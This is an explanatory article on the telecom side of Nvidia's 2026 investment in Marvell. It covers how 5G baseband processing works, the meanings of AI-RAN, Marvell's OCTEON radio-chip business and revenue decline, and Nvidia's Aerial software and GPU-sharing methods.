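# Nvidia, Marvell and AI-RAN: the telecom side of the 2026 partnership

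## How a mobile network computes, and what AI-RAN means

On 31 March 2026 Nvidia, the American company whose processors do most of the world's AI computing, invested $2 billion in Marvell, an American designer of processors and network chips. Most of their partnership concerns data centres, but one part concerns mobile phone networks. The two companies said they would turn these networks into infrastructure for AI using Aerial, Nvidia's platform for running a radio network on Nvidia processors. Marvell's chips already run inside base stations from Nokia and Samsung, where they do much of the work that Nvidia wants its own processors to do.

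The radio access network (RAN) consists of the antennas, radios and computers that connect phones to a mobile operator's network. It links to the core network, which identifies subscribers, tracks their location and passes their traffic to and from the internet. An AI-RAN is a RAN that uses AI to improve the radio link, shares its computers with other AI work, or does both.

### From the phone to the core network

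When someone sends a photograph from a phone, the phone cuts the file into packets, encrypts them, adds redundant bits to protect against errors and transmits the result as a radio wave. At the mast, the radio unit amplifies the wave, turns it into numbers and does the first part of the signal processing. The numbers travel over a link called the fronthaul to the distributed unit, a computer at the foot of the mast or some distance away, which recovers the bits. The distributed unit also schedules which phone may transmit on which frequencies and when, and requests another copy of any block that arrives damaged.

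The central unit then decrypts the packets, puts them in order and keeps apart traffic that needs different qualities of service. A separate control part sets up each phone's connection and manages its handover to the next cell. The photograph then goes to the core network and out to the internet. Data for the phone takes the same route in reverse.

Operators can place these units far apart, or put two or all three in one place. The survey *From Centralized RAN to Open RAN* (2024) gives expected distances of 1 to 20 km between the radio unit and the distributed unit, 20 to 40 km between the distributed unit and the central unit, and up to 300 km between the central unit and the core.

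The baseband is the computing that turns radio signals into data and back, and most of it happens in the distributed unit. It is hard because it has to meet strict deadlines. 5G divides time into slots, which last as little as half a millisecond in commonly used configurations, according to *ScaleRAN* (2026). A new slot arrives whether or not the computer has finished with the last one. Work on successive slots can overlap, so decoding one slot may take a few milliseconds, but some of the calculations involved must finish in less than one millisecond, according to *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (Chih-Lin I, Xu and colleagues, 2026). If the computer falls behind even briefly, retransmissions pile up, phones lose synchronisation and cells drop out, according to *Eunoia* (Wu, Milenković and colleagues, 2026). A good average speed is therefore not enough if the slowest slots miss their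 deadlines.

### Layer 1 and the 7.2 split

Engineers divide the baseband into layers. Layer 1, the physical layer, processes the signal itself, and Layer 2, above it, handles scheduling and retransmission. *Hardware Acceleration for Open Radio Access Networks* (Kundu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a survey from Nvidia, puts Layer 1 at about 85% of the RAN's processing for a 5G carrier with 100 MHz of spectrum and 64 antennas.

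5G sends data on thousands of narrow frequencies, or subcarriers, at the same time. A 100 MHz carrier with the usual 30 kHz spacing has 3,276 of them. In each of a slot's fourteen symbol periods, every subcarrier carries one complex number, whose size and angle stand for a few bits. The antenna receives all of this as a single wave, and a Fourier transform separates it again. If $r_0, \dots, r_{N-1}$ are the samples of the wave during one symbol period, the value on subcarrier $k$ is

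$$y_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} r_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}.$$

Computing every $y_k$ directly takes about $N^2$ multiplications. The fast Fourier transform takes on the order of $N \log_2 N$, which for $N = 4096$ is about 49,000 instead of 17 million. Before the transform, the receiver discards the cyclic prefix, a copy of the end of each symbol that the transmitter places before the symbol so that echoes of the previous one don't interfere with it.

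The value that comes out is still not the value that the phone sent, because walls and distance have weakened and rotated it. For one antenna and one stream of data,

$$y_k = h_k x_k + n_k,$$

where $x_k$ is what the phone sent, $h_k$ is the effect of the channel and $n_k$ is noise. Channel estimation means finding $h_k$. The phone includes pilot symbols that the network knows in advance, so the receiver can divide what arrived by what it knows the phone sent, and interpolate for the subcarriers in between. Equalisation then undoes the channel, in the simplest case by dividing $y_k$ by the estimate of $h_k$. With several antennas and several streams $h_k$ becomes a matrix, and the receiver has to solve a small system of equations again and again across the carrier. When the phone moves fast the estimates go stale within a few slots or less.

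Beamforming uses multiple antennas to aim a signal at one phone. The base station multiplies the signal at each antenna by its own complex weight, chosen so that the signals add up in that phone's direction and largely cancel towards others. Massive MIMO is beamforming with many antennas, often 64, that aim separate beams at several users on the same frequencies.

Error correction is the last step on the uplink. The receiver converts each equalised symbol into probabilities for its bits. The redundant bits that the phone added must satisfy a large set of parity equations, and the decoder checks these repeatedly, revising its estimates until all of them hold. If decoding fails, the network requests a retransmission. Kundu and colleagues count error correction among the most demanding tasks in Layer 1, and it is the task that chip designers most often move into dedicated circuits.

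This chain can be split between mast and computer at different points. At 2,000 slots a second, a 100 MHz carrier yields about 92 million complex numbers per second for each antenna, or almost six billion for 64 antennas if every slot carried traffic from phones. Sending every antenna's signal down the fronthaul keeps the radio unit simple but requires a link with very high capacity. Putting all of Layer 1 at the antenna reduces the capacity needed but makes the radio unit expensive. The common compromise is the "7.2" split, which runs through the middle of Layer 1. The radio unit does the Fourier transform, the cyclic prefix and the digital beamforming, together known as Low-PHY. The distributed unit does channel estimation, equalisation and error correction, together known as High-PHY. Fronthaul traffic then grows with the number of separate data streams rather than the number of antennas,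 as *Modulation Compression in Next Generation RAN* (2020) explains. With eight streams and 64 antennas, the fronthaul carries about an eighth as many numbers as it would if it carried every antenna's signal.

The split also creates a timing problem, because fronthaul packets must arrive within a window of microseconds and the radio unit discards late ones. *ProtO-RU* (Zhou, Khooi and colleagues, 2025) describes a radio unit built entirely in software on ordinary processors. It worked with commercial phones, but it needed downlink data about five slots before transmission, while commercial radio units usually need it less than one slot ahead. This result suggests why commercial units use purpose-built or reprogrammable chips. It also matters for Marvell, because a GPU in the distributed unit takes over only the upper part of Layer 1, so the radio unit still needs a chip.

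### Three kinds of chip, and two ways to attach them

Custom silicon, or an ASIC, is a chip designed for one purpose and usually for one customer. It wastes little power on functions it doesn't need, but its software works only on that chip, and the equipment maker has to recover the design cost from sales of base stations. That has become harder because revenue from RAN equipment and software fell from about $45 billion in 2022 to $35 billion in 2024, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *RAN silicon rethink*. Merchant silicon, which a chipmaker sells to any buyer, spreads the design cost over more customers.

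A general-purpose CPU, the kind of processor in any server, spreads its development cost over an even larger market. CPUs handle the upper layers easily but have more difficulty with Layer 1, mainly because of error correction. Intel builds an error-correction circuit into the processor. AMD offers one on a separate card, which Ericsson has tended to regard as an added expense. Samsung has been evaluating software that would run on AMD's many-core chips without such a circuit.

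Layer 1 largely repeats the same arithmetic over thousands of subcarriers and dozens of antennas, which suits GPUs because they do many calculations in parallel. Aerial runs the distributed unit's whole share of Layer 1 on a GPU. The usual objections are price and power use. At a June 2026 event held by the French operator Orange, Nokia, which had chosen GPUs, argued that because they sell in large numbers, they improve so quickly that a network built on them can run algorithms nobody has invented yet. Ericsson, which had chosen its own custom chips, answered that they use less power, have more predictable timing and already have room for AI, as the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Orange’s OpenTech 2026 Highlights the AI-RAN Silicon Divide and TCO Reality Check* reported.

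Designers must also choose how the accelerator connects to the host CPU. In look-aside acceleration, the CPU runs Layer 1 but sends individual tasks, typically error correction, to the accelerator and takes the results back. In inline acceleration, data flow straight through the accelerator, which does all High-PHY processing between the fronthaul and Layer 2. Look-aside is older and simpler, but every hand-over copies data back and forth, and Kundu and colleagues argue that this copying becomes the bottleneck with massive MIMO. *Sionna Research Kit* (2025) describes an Nvidia board that avoids the copying because its CPU and GPU share memory.

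This choice is separate from the choice of chip, though people often confuse the two. A GPU can work in either mode, and Marvell's OCTEON Fusion baseband chips, which are not GPUs, work inline. Simple speed comparisons between inline and look-aside chips are unreliable because the chips do different amounts of the job. Chih-Lin I and colleagues conclude that a fair test must compare complete cell sites with the same spectrum, antennas, traffic and AI load, and must report missed deadlines, power and cost per cell as well as throughput. Vendors rarely provide such a comparison when they make claims about a single chip.

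### Virtualised RAN and Open RAN

In a traditional base station, one vendor supplies the hardware and software as a sealed unit. Virtualised RAN separates the two, so the baseband runs as software on standard servers, with or without an accelerator. Samsung built a network of this kind for Verizon in the United States, using Intel processors. According to Omdia, virtualised RAN made up only 10% of the baseband market in 2023, but the firm expected that share to more than double by 2028.

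Open RAN uses published interfaces between the parts of the network, such as the 7.2 fronthaul, so that an operator can buy a radio unit from one vendor and a distributed unit from another. The specifications come from the O-RAN Alliance, which five large operators founded in 2018. A virtualised network isn't necessarily open, because a single vendor can still supply all of it with private interfaces. The O-RAN Alliance has also specified a common software interface to accelerators, meant to let an operator change chips without rewriting the baseband software. Chih-Lin I and colleagues note that in practice changing chips also requires matching memory layouts and real-time data queues, so baseband software is less portable than the word "open" suggests.

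### The three senses of AI-RAN

The term AI-RAN is in common use largely because of the AI-RAN Alliance, an industry group that began in February 2024 with eleven members. They included Nvidia, Nokia, Ericsson, Samsung and the operators SoftBank and T-Mobile, but not Marvell. By February 2026 the alliance had 132 members. It publishes reference designs and test results but says it is not a standards body. Nvidia has a strong position in the alliance, whose *Working Groups* page lists Nvidia employees as chairs of the technical steering committee and one of the three working groups.

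Each working group covers one sense of the term. The AI-RAN Alliance's *Vision and Mission White Paper* (2024) defines AI-for-RAN as "the integration of AI into RAN to significantly enhance RAN performance", for example by sending more data over the same spectrum. A typical case is a receiver that uses a neural network for channel estimation and equalisation. Ericsson, which is evaluating such receivers, reports that well-engineered conventional algorithms often come close to ideal performance already. They fall further short for users at the edge of a cell or moving at high speed. Averaging over all users could therefore hide most of the benefit of a neural receiver, while testing only these harder cases would exaggerate it.

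AI-and-RAN means "shared infrastructure between RAN and AI workloads", with the aim of earning money from computers that would otherwise be partly idle. Wu and colleagues at Rice University tested this by running a small 5G network and a large language model for controlling robots on the same Nvidia processor. When nothing managed the sharing, the language model took most of the GPU, uplink processing overran its 3-millisecond limit, and the radio network stalled after two minutes. The network ran stably with their scheduler, Eunoia, which predicts from the radio traffic how much of the GPU the next slot will need and leaves the rest to the language model.

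An emulation with 27 cells compared Eunoia with fixed shares of the GPU. A fixed share large enough for the radio work protected the network but slowed the language model, and a smaller one damaged the radio service. Nvidia's standard tools adjust the shares too slowly to keep up with the radio work. One takes about 0.3 seconds and another takes 7 seconds, according to *Weaver* (2026). Even the shorter time spans 600 half-millisecond slots. So sharing is feasible, at least in a laboratory, but the spare capacity that an operator could sell changes from one slot to the next.

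The Alliance defines AI-on-RAN as "new RAN services to enhance AI applications running at the network edge", that is, on computers close to the users. In one of its examples, video analysis, a camera sends pictures over the mobile network to a model at a nearby site, and the network guarantees the connection the model needs. The Alliance's wording has since changed, and its February 2026 release describes AI-on-RAN as deploying AI directly on mobile network infrastructure, which sounds much like AI-and-RAN. Wu and colleagues distinguish the two by customer, which seems the most usable approach: AI-on-RAN serves the people and machines connected to the network, while AI-and-RAN runs work unrelated to the network.

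The three should be judged separately, because evidence for one is not strong evidence for the others. AI-for-RAN has to beat a good conventional algorithm on the radio link, and it may not need new hardware. Ericsson maintains that no important improvement in radio performance inherently requires a GPU, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AI-RAN Reality Check*, though Ericsson sells custom silicon and so has reason to take this view. AI-and-RAN could fail commercially even if the sharing worked perfectly, because there might be too few buyers for the spare computing. AI-on-RAN depends on applications that need a computer within a few kilometres, and Yago Tenorio, Verizon's chief technology officer, has said that the much smaller number of data centres that house its core network would be enough. *Nokia says AI-RAN nears commercial deployment as radio networks grow 10%* (Tomás,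 2026) reported that the Finnish operator Elisa ran voice, mobile data and AI work together on Nokia's platform, which is evidence about sharing but not about whether AI improves the radio link.

Vendors' use of the AI-RAN label makes these distinctions harder to follow. The mobile industry's standards body, 3GPP, has AI features in several strands of its work but no single specification called AI-RAN, so a company can apply the name to almost anything. A GPU that runs ordinary Layer 1 algorithms, with no trained model and no other work on the machine, meets none of the Alliance's three definitions. It is a virtualised RAN on a different processor, and it has to compete with custom silicon and CPUs on performance, power and price.

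## Marvell's base-station chip business before the deal, 2018 to early 2026

Marvell acquired OCTEON, the chip family behind its base-station business, when it bought the chip designer Cavium. The takeover closed on 6 July 2018 (Marvell, 2018) and cost $6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Marvell completes acquisition of semiconductor maker Cavium* (2018). Cavium also made server processors and network cards. RCR Wireless News (2018) listed its two products for mobile networks as Octeon, a processor for infrastructure, and Octeon Fusion, a processor for base stations.

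Marvell still splits base-station work between two chip lines. OCTEON chips handle packets, including what the industry calls transport, which means routing and encrypting traffic between the base station and the rest of the network. OCTEON Fusion chips do the baseband work, and one base station can contain both.

Marvell sells its chips to equipment makers, who put their own names on the product, so the public rarely hears of it. RCR Wireless News called it a "silent partner" to the large vendors and counted Nokia, Samsung and Fujitsu among its customers. Some customers buy a standard "merchant" chip that is available to anyone, while others pay for a custom version that adds their own designs to the same platform to meet their requirements.

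### The Samsung and Nokia agreements of 2020

Marvell had already supplied several generations of baseband and transport chips for Samsung's base stations when the two companies extended their agreement in 2020. The new chips were for massive MIMO radio units, where the beamforming calculations had become much heavier. They combined Marvell's OCTEON Fusion platform with Samsung's technology.

Nokia's agreement followed from its costly mistake of building its 5G equipment around FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer can rearrange after manufacture. Nokia had bought its rival Alcatel-Lucent, and FPGAs made it easier to merge the two companies' product lines. But they cost more than a system-on-chip, which puts the processors and fixed circuits for a job on one piece of silicon. Huawei, Ericsson, ZTE and Samsung all used systems-on-chip and could undercut Nokia on price, according to Futurum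 Group's *Nokia and Marvell Collaborate to Boost Nokia’s 5G Infrastructure Game*. Nokia had been counting on Intel to supply replacements, but Intel was late.

Converge Digest's *Nokia looks to Marvell for 5G silicon development* (2020) reported that Nokia turned to Marvell on 4 March 2020. The two companies would develop several generations of custom chips for AirScale, Nokia's base-station range, combining Nokia's wireless technology with Marvell's Arm-based processors. The chips would carry the ReefShark brand, which Nokia already used for a family of chips meant to reduce the size, cost and energy use of each cell site by combining functions on a single chip. TechRadar's *Nokia secures 5G chip partnerships with Intel and Marvell* reported that Nokia signed a parallel agreement with Intel for the same family. ReefShark therefore covered more than one design and included other companies'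 technology as well as Nokia's, and Nokia's engineers had to support two processor architectures at once.

The agreement expanded Marvell's telecom business. Its annual sales to telecom equipment makers rose from about $370 million in the year before the agreement to almost $908 million by early 2022, according to an article from the telecom news site Light Reading that Cenerva republished. Light Reading counted five notable sellers of Layer 1 chips outside China: AMD, Intel, Marvell, Nvidia and Qualcomm. These chips brought in a tiny share of revenue for the four companies other than Marvell. At Marvell, telecom came to provide nearly a fifth of all sales, and Nokia was the largest 5G customer.

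### What is on an OCTEON 10 Fusion chip

The OCTEON 10 generation moved Marvell's telecom chips to a 5-nanometre manufacturing process, which fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power for the same work. In November 2022, Marvell (2022) and Nokia announced the first of these chips to join the ReefShark family, a transport chip. The baseband version, OCTEON 10 Fusion, followed in February 2023. Marvell (2023) said it had twice the capacity of the previous generation and was already in production.

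An OCTEON 10 Fusion chip contains general-purpose Arm cores, programmable signal processors, hardware accelerators and an AI engine. In chips of this kind, designers divide the work according to how much of the arithmetic they can fix in advance:

| Part of the chip | What it is | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 accelerators | Circuits that each perform one operation | Fourier transforms and error correction, which hardly vary from one vendor to another |
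| Digital signal processors | Programmable cores specialised in multiplying and adding | Channel estimation and equalisation, where vendors want to use their own algorithms |
| Arm Neoverse N2 cores | General-purpose processor cores | Control of the chip, and scheduling if the base station's design puts it there |
| Networking and security accelerators | Circuits for handling packets | Receiving fronthaul packets, encrypting and decrypting traffic |
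| AI engine | A circuit for running trained models | Choosing beams for massive MIMO |

Because the chip works inline, a slot of uplink data passes through these parts without going to a host processor in between, and the recovered bits then go to the software that runs Layer 2.

The same family also works in radio units, including massive MIMO units with 64 or more transmitting and receiving antennas. Marvell and the American chipmaker Analog Devices developed a reference design for a radio with 32 of each. Marvell's Peter Carson told RCR Wireless News in *Latest chip from Marvell simplifies transition to cloud-native RAN* that the radio could handle 300 MHz of spectrum at once and save up to 40% of the power, but he did not say what the saving was measured against. Designers can chain several chips together for larger sites, according to Marvell's fiscal 2026 annual report (*Form 10-K*).

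Three years before the Nvidia partnership, Marvell was already selling a baseband chip with an AI engine that could run trained models in the path of the radio signal, providing AI-for-RAN without a GPU. Marvell gave no measured gain in radio performance at the launch, so the engine is evidence of what the chip was built to do, but not of how well the AI works. The engine was meant for radio tasks, and Marvell did not offer it as spare capacity that an operator could sell to other users.

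Marvell's main selling point was that the same chip could serve both traditional and virtualised networks. It could sit on the vendor's own circuit board in a traditional base station, or on an accelerator card, such as the one Dell sold for standard servers, in a virtualised one. Joel Brand, then Marvell's senior director of wireless marketing, argued that other new chips for virtualised networks differed from those already in operators' networks in performance, features and power use, and that reusing proven silicon and software would avoid having to relearn these.

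This was a reasonable argument, since vendors spend years tuning Layer 1 software. But Marvell's design kept much of the dependence on specific hardware that virtualisation was supposed to remove. An operator could choose its own server but would still need Marvell's card and Layer 1 software written for it.

### The fall in carrier revenue, and a partial recovery

Marvell reported its telecom sales as "carrier infrastructure". This category covers chips for broadband equipment, switches, routers and optical links as well as for the RAN, so the figures below are an upper limit on base-station chip sales. Marvell's fiscal years end around the end of January, so fiscal 2025 is roughly calendar 2024.

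| Period | Carrier revenue | Share of Marvell's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | $1,084.0 million | 18% |
| Fiscal 2024 | $1,051.9 million | 19% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $338.2 million | 6% |
| First nine months of fiscal 2026 | $436.3 million | 7% |

Marvell's carrier revenue fell by 68% in fiscal 2025. The shrinking market for RAN equipment can account for only a small part of that decline. Global sales of the equipment fell by about an eighth in 2024, from $40 billion to $35 billion on Omdia's figures, because operators had earned little from 5G and cut their spending.

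Most of the rest of the decline probably came from operators in North America using up inventories they had built earlier, which makes orders for new chips fall much further than the use of equipment. Marvell's sales of office-network chips, which go to a different group of customers, also halved that year. That fits this explanation better than one specific to radio.

Marvell's dependence on Nokia made matters worse. In December 2023 the American operator AT&T, which used Nokia equipment in about a third of its network, decided to move to Ericsson. Sales at Nokia's mobile networks business fell 31% in the first half of 2024, compared with 16% at the equivalent Ericsson unit, by Light Reading's figures. Marvell's revenue from shipments to Finland, Nokia's home country, doubled to $380.4 million in fiscal 2024 and then fell to $112.9 million. The pattern is consistent with Nokia having overstocked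 and then stopped buying, although Marvell cautions that a shipment's destination doesn't reliably identify the customer.

Quarterly revenue recovered from a low of $71.8 million in the first quarter of fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2026, Marvell reported $138.4 million for the first quarter, $130.1 million for the second and $167.8 million for the third. The total, $436.3 million, was 88% more than in the same nine months a year before, but about half the revenue for those months of fiscal 2024. (IEEE Techblog's *Marvell shrinking share of the RAN custom silicon market* misprints the total as "$436.3 billion"; the whole company's revenue for the period was about $6 billion.) In August 2024, Matt Murphy, Marvell's chief executive, told analysts that he could see a way back to about $1 billion a year. Sales in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 were equivalent to $671 million a year.

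Marvell's last separate figure for carrier sales is for the quarter that ended on 1 November 2025, five months before the Nvidia deal. From the next quarter, the company combined carrier sales with sales to offices, consumers and industry in a single category, "communications and other", so nobody outside the company can follow the carrier trend after that.

The recovery is also a poor guide to future chips, because sales of existing chips can recover while the company spends less on replacing them. In the autumn of 2024 Marvell began a restructuring that moved research spending towards data centres and reduced it for new products in every other market. It recorded $702.7 million in charges that fiscal year and cancelled some future products. Marvell did not name them, so it isn't certain that any were for base stations. By fiscal 2026 data centres brought in $6.1 billion, or 74% of revenue,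 and telecom chips had to compete for engineers with much faster-growing products.

### Why custom radio chips became hard to pay for

A chip designer spends most of the development money before selling anything. If $F$ is the cost of the design, $c$ the cost of manufacturing one chip and $N$ the number sold over the design's life, the average cost per chip is

$$c + \frac{F}{N}.$$

Suppose that a custom baseband chip costs $150 million to design and $200 each to manufacture, and that it sells for $450. These numbers are invented, since neither Marvell nor its customers publish theirs. In the second row, volume falls 48%, the same percentage by which revenue at Samsung's network business fell between 2022 and 2024, from 5.39 trillion won to 2.82 trillion. In the third row, half of the remaining base stations switch to standard processors.

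| Case | Chips sold | Design cost per chip | Total cost per chip | Result over the design's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 1,000,000 | $150 | $350 | $100 million profit |
| Sales fall 48% | 520,000 | $288 | $488 | $20 million loss |
| Half of the rest switch | 260,000 | $577 | $777 | $85 million loss |

The design breaks even at 600,000 chips, but even in the last row each chip sells for $250 more than it costs to make. Once the design money is spent, it makes sense to keep selling the chip for as long as anyone wants it. The harder decision is whether to pay for the next one. A supplier and its customer can therefore have a healthy business in current chips and no plan for a successor.

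Marvell's shared platform softens this problem but doesn't remove it. Part of the design cost, $F_s$, is common to all customers, and another part, $F_i$, is specific to customer $i$, who buys $N_i$ chips. If all customers together buy $N$ chips, the average cost for customer $i$ is

$$c + \frac{F_s}{N} + \frac{F_i}{N_i}.$$

If Samsung leaves, $N$ falls and Nokia's chips become more expensive to supply, even if Nokia orders as many as before. Marvell has few ways to replace a lost customer. Five vendors had about 95% of the RAN market in 2023. Huawei and Ericsson design their own chips, and American sanctions prevent Marvell from supplying the Chinese vendors. That leaves Nokia and Samsung, and Samsung's share fell from 6.1% in 2023 to 4.8% in 2024.

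Customers can pay part of a chip's design cost in advance through non-recurring engineering fees. Marvell's *Form 10-K* lists the risk that customers may refuse to pay these fees or may pay too little to cover the costs. In January 2026, Light Reading wrote that Marvell appeared concerned about the return on custom radio chips for particular vendors, according to a reader's comment quoting the article on the IEEE Techblog page.

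The example leaves out running costs, which are the best argument for custom chips. An operator may pay more for a chip that uses less electricity over ten years. Ericsson still makes nearly all its RAN sales from purpose-built equipment, based partly on its own silicon, and it can spread the design cost over a much larger business than Samsung's. The cost pressure therefore affects vendors with small volumes first. It could also reach Ericsson, whose managers already talk of running the same software on several kinds of hardware, if standard processors keep closing the performance gap.

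### Samsung looks for alternatives

Samsung fits this pattern closely. Light Reading's *Fragile Samsung deal with Marvell shows challenge for RAN chipmakers*, which IEEE Techblog summarised, reported that custom Marvell silicon for Samsung's future 5G and 6G equipment had begun to look uneconomic. Samsung answered that the two companies "continue to collaborate on chips", but added that it had designed and manufactured its own modem chips for more than 30 years and was working with partners other than Marvell on chips for baseband hardware. Mentioning those alternatives suggests that Samsung was not satisfied with Marvell, though it did not say it was leaving.

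The larger threat to Marvell was that Samsung might stop needing custom baseband chips. By the end of 2025 Samsung supported about 53,000 virtualised sites, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. Many were in the network of Verizon, which had given Samsung a $6.65 billion contract. Vodafone planned to use only virtualised equipment from Samsung in Germany and other markets. Alok Shah, a vice-president at Samsung Networks, said the company still sold purpose-built baseband units to some customers. Asked whether it would eventually phase them out, he said, "I do believe that it's a matter of time."

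Shah's two reasons were that virtualised RAN had reached parity in performance and that building a modem chip was expensive "even for a company like Samsung that's really good at semiconductors". The first is a vendor's judgement of its own product, and Shah acknowledged that some competitors disagree. Several operators gave it some outside support when they confirmed in field evaluations that one server with Intel's newest processor could do work that had previously needed two. The second reason is more convincing because Samsung has its own chip business and would know the cost.

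Marvell had tried to prevent this outcome. When it launched OCTEON 10 Fusion in 2023 for both existing and virtualised networks, Samsung's head of network research, June Moon, praised the collaboration in both areas. Three years later, Samsung had chosen a standard processor for virtualised networks, the kind that was growing, with Intel as its primary supplier for commercial use. Samsung was evaluating AMD and Arm-based processors as alternatives, though Shah said that no customer was pressing for a second platform.

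Virtualisation does not remove all of Marvell's business with Samsung, because it replaces the baseband computer but not the chip in the radio unit, and the 2020 agreement covered chips for radio units too. Marvell doesn't publish how its sales divide between baseband and radio-unit chips.

Nokia had closer ties to Marvell. In January 2026 Marvell was still Nokia's main silicon partner for Layer 1, and Nokia had contracts for custom Marvell silicon into the mid-2030s, according to IEEE Techblog's *Nvidia’s $2 billion investment in Marvell*. But by then Nokia had also taken $1 billion from Nvidia and begun adapting its baseband software to run on GPUs.

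## Nvidia's move into radio networks, up to March 2026

Nvidia had wanted its GPUs in radio networks for years before it invested in Nokia. In 2019 it and Ericsson said they would explore the idea, but Ericsson did not take it beyond early conversations, according to The Mobile Network's *Nvidia adds AI vision to evolving vRAN ambition* (2024). In 2023 the Japanese operator NTT Docomo launched a commercial 5G service using Fujitsu's baseband software on ordinary servers, with an Nvidia card handling Layer 1. According to Nvidia's *Enabling the World’s First GPU-Accelerated 5G Open RAN for NTT DOCOMO*, Docomo said the new equipment cut total cost by up to 30% and base-station power by up to 50% compared with its standard proprietary network. The launch showed that a GPU could carry customers' traffic, but the savings are best cases against unnamed equipment, so they don't show how a GPU compares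 with current custom silicon.

Fujitsu is not among the five vendors that share most of the RAN market. To reach most operators, Nvidia needed Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung to rewrite their Layer 1 software for GPUs, and by early 2025 none of them had a product that ran Layer 1 on GPUs.

### How Aerial processes a slot

The part of Aerial that does Layer 1 is a software library called cuPHY. It works inline and follows the 7.2 split. It needs no accelerator apart from the GPU, according to Nvidia's *Aerial cuPHY Developer Guide*, though a separate network card handles the fronthaul link and keeps the clock. For data coming from phones, Nvidia's *Aerial cuPHY Components* describes roughly this sequence:

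1. Layer 2 sends a message about the coming slot, with the phones that will transmit and the frequencies they will use. Software on the CPU translates it into tasks for the GPU.
2. Fronthaul packets arrive from the radio unit. The network card copies them directly into the GPU's memory.
3. The GPU puts the packets in order, decompresses them and fills a grid of 3,276 subcarriers by 14 symbol periods by up to 16 antenna ports.
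4. It estimates the channel in two passes, first roughly from the pilot symbols and then with a filter that refines the result. It also estimates noise and interference, then equalises the signal.
5. It runs error correction and sends the recovered bits to Layer 2, with a report of which blocks failed.

For data going to phones, the GPU adds the redundant bits, maps the data onto a similar grid and compresses the result. The network card then sends each packet at a scheduled time.

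Each step consists of one or more small programs called kernels, which many threads run at the same time on different parts of the grid. One set of kernels can also process several cells together. Starting each kernel takes time, so Aerial launches the whole downlink sequence as one prepared graph.

The grid for a 100 MHz carrier holds 3,276 × 14 = 45,864 values per antenna in each slot, or 92 million a second. If twenty cells with four antennas each receive at once, the GPU must process about 3.7 million values per slot. Handling them one at a time would leave 0.14 nanoseconds for each, less than one clock cycle of an ordinary processor. Memory is a smaller problem because, at four bytes per value, the full 16-port grid takes about 2.9 MB per cell.

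By the same figures, four downlink streams at eight bits per value would carry 2.9 gigabits a second. The peak advertised in Nvidia's *Aerial CUDA-Accelerated RAN 24-2.1* is 1.38 gigabits a second per cell, because uplink slots, pilot symbols, control messages and redundant bits take up the rest.

5G networks of this kind use the same frequencies for uplink and downlink, alternating between them. One pattern that Aerial supports has three downlink slots, a mixed slot and then an uplink slot, so a full uplink slot arrives every 2.5 ms. In the Rice University experiments, uplink processing had to finish within 3 ms. A GPU that took the full 3 ms would still be processing one uplink slot when the next arrived. It can overlap the two, but if each needed the whole GPU for more than 2.5 ms, the backlog would keep growing. Less than 2.5 ms of full GPU time is available for each uplink slot, because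 the GPU also has to process downlink slots.

If Aerial's Layer 1 runs late, it drops messages from Layer 2 as an emergency measure until it has caught up, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Aerial CUDA-Accelerated RAN*. Phones lose data in the meantime, but the cell has a chance to recover.

According to the same notes, a GH200, Nvidia's data-centre module with a CPU and a GPU, can handle 20 ordinary four-antenna cells at peak load. Massive MIMO is much more demanding, and release 25-1 supported only one 64-antenna cell at peak load, or three at average load. Release 25-2 raised the peak-load figure to six, but Nvidia does not name the GPU used, so better software may not account for the whole improvement. Each of the six cells could handle eight uplink streams, but only four streams with a setting that meets a tighter deadline by returning phones' acknowledgements early.

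### Sharing the GPU with other work

A radio network needs enough capacity for its busiest moments, so a GPU that runs only radio work is partly idle most of the time. The simplest way to use the spare capacity is to partition the chip. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU into isolated parts with their own memory and computing units, so a language model in one part can't take resources from the radio software in another.

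Kundu, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *AI-RAN* that Nvidia engineers had demonstrated this on a GH200 server. The engineers gave up to 40% of one GPU to a 5G base station with a 100 MHz carrier and four antennas, and the remaining 60% to AI, including a chatbot that a user could reach over the same 5G network. Utilisation rose well above what the radio work alone needed. But the description suggests that the test ran a single cell. If so, 40% of the chip was a generous allowance, because Nvidia rates it at 20 such cells. A later test of Aerial with MIG and eight cells at peak load was more demanding.

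The drawback is that each partition has to be large enough for the worst case. *Stochastic AI Model Placement for AI-and-RAN Coexistence in 6G Networks* (2026) provides the numbers for an example. On an older Nvidia GPU, the A100X, one 100 MHz cell needs about 9 of the chip's 108 multiprocessors (its blocks of computing units) at average load and 18 at peak. MIG divides the chip into seven slices of 14 multiprocessors, with a few left over. For a site with four cells, this gives:

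| Radio load | Multiprocessors needed | Slices for radio | Slices left for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 36 | 3 | 4 |
| Peak | 72 | 6 | 1 |

An operator that reserves enough capacity for peak radio traffic can sell only one slice out of seven, although four are free on average. Most of the spare capacity in AI-and-RAN therefore can't be sold unless the split between AI and radio work changes with traffic.

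How quickly the GPU can be redivided between radio and other work also matters. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service, an alternative to MIG, caps how much of the GPU each program may use but gives neither priority. With a fixed cap, Wu and colleagues had to assign 108 of a GPU's 132 multiprocessors to the radio work to keep it safe. Their scheduler, Eunoia, resets the division for every slot in steps of two multiprocessors. Each reset takes less than 27 microseconds, about 5% of a slot.

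Eunoia aims to allocate enough capacity for the 99.8th percentile of the radio's demand. Even with perfect predictions, demand would exceed the allocation in about four slots a second. These overruns needn't cause missed deadlines, because the work can continue into the next slot, but they are a reason operators will want long tests before they accept this kind of sharing. *ScaleRAN* takes a related approach with another Nvidia feature, Green Contexts, and both predicts demand and responds to the current load. Wu and colleagues object that Green Contexts require changes to each application's code, which is awkward if the applications belong to outside customers.

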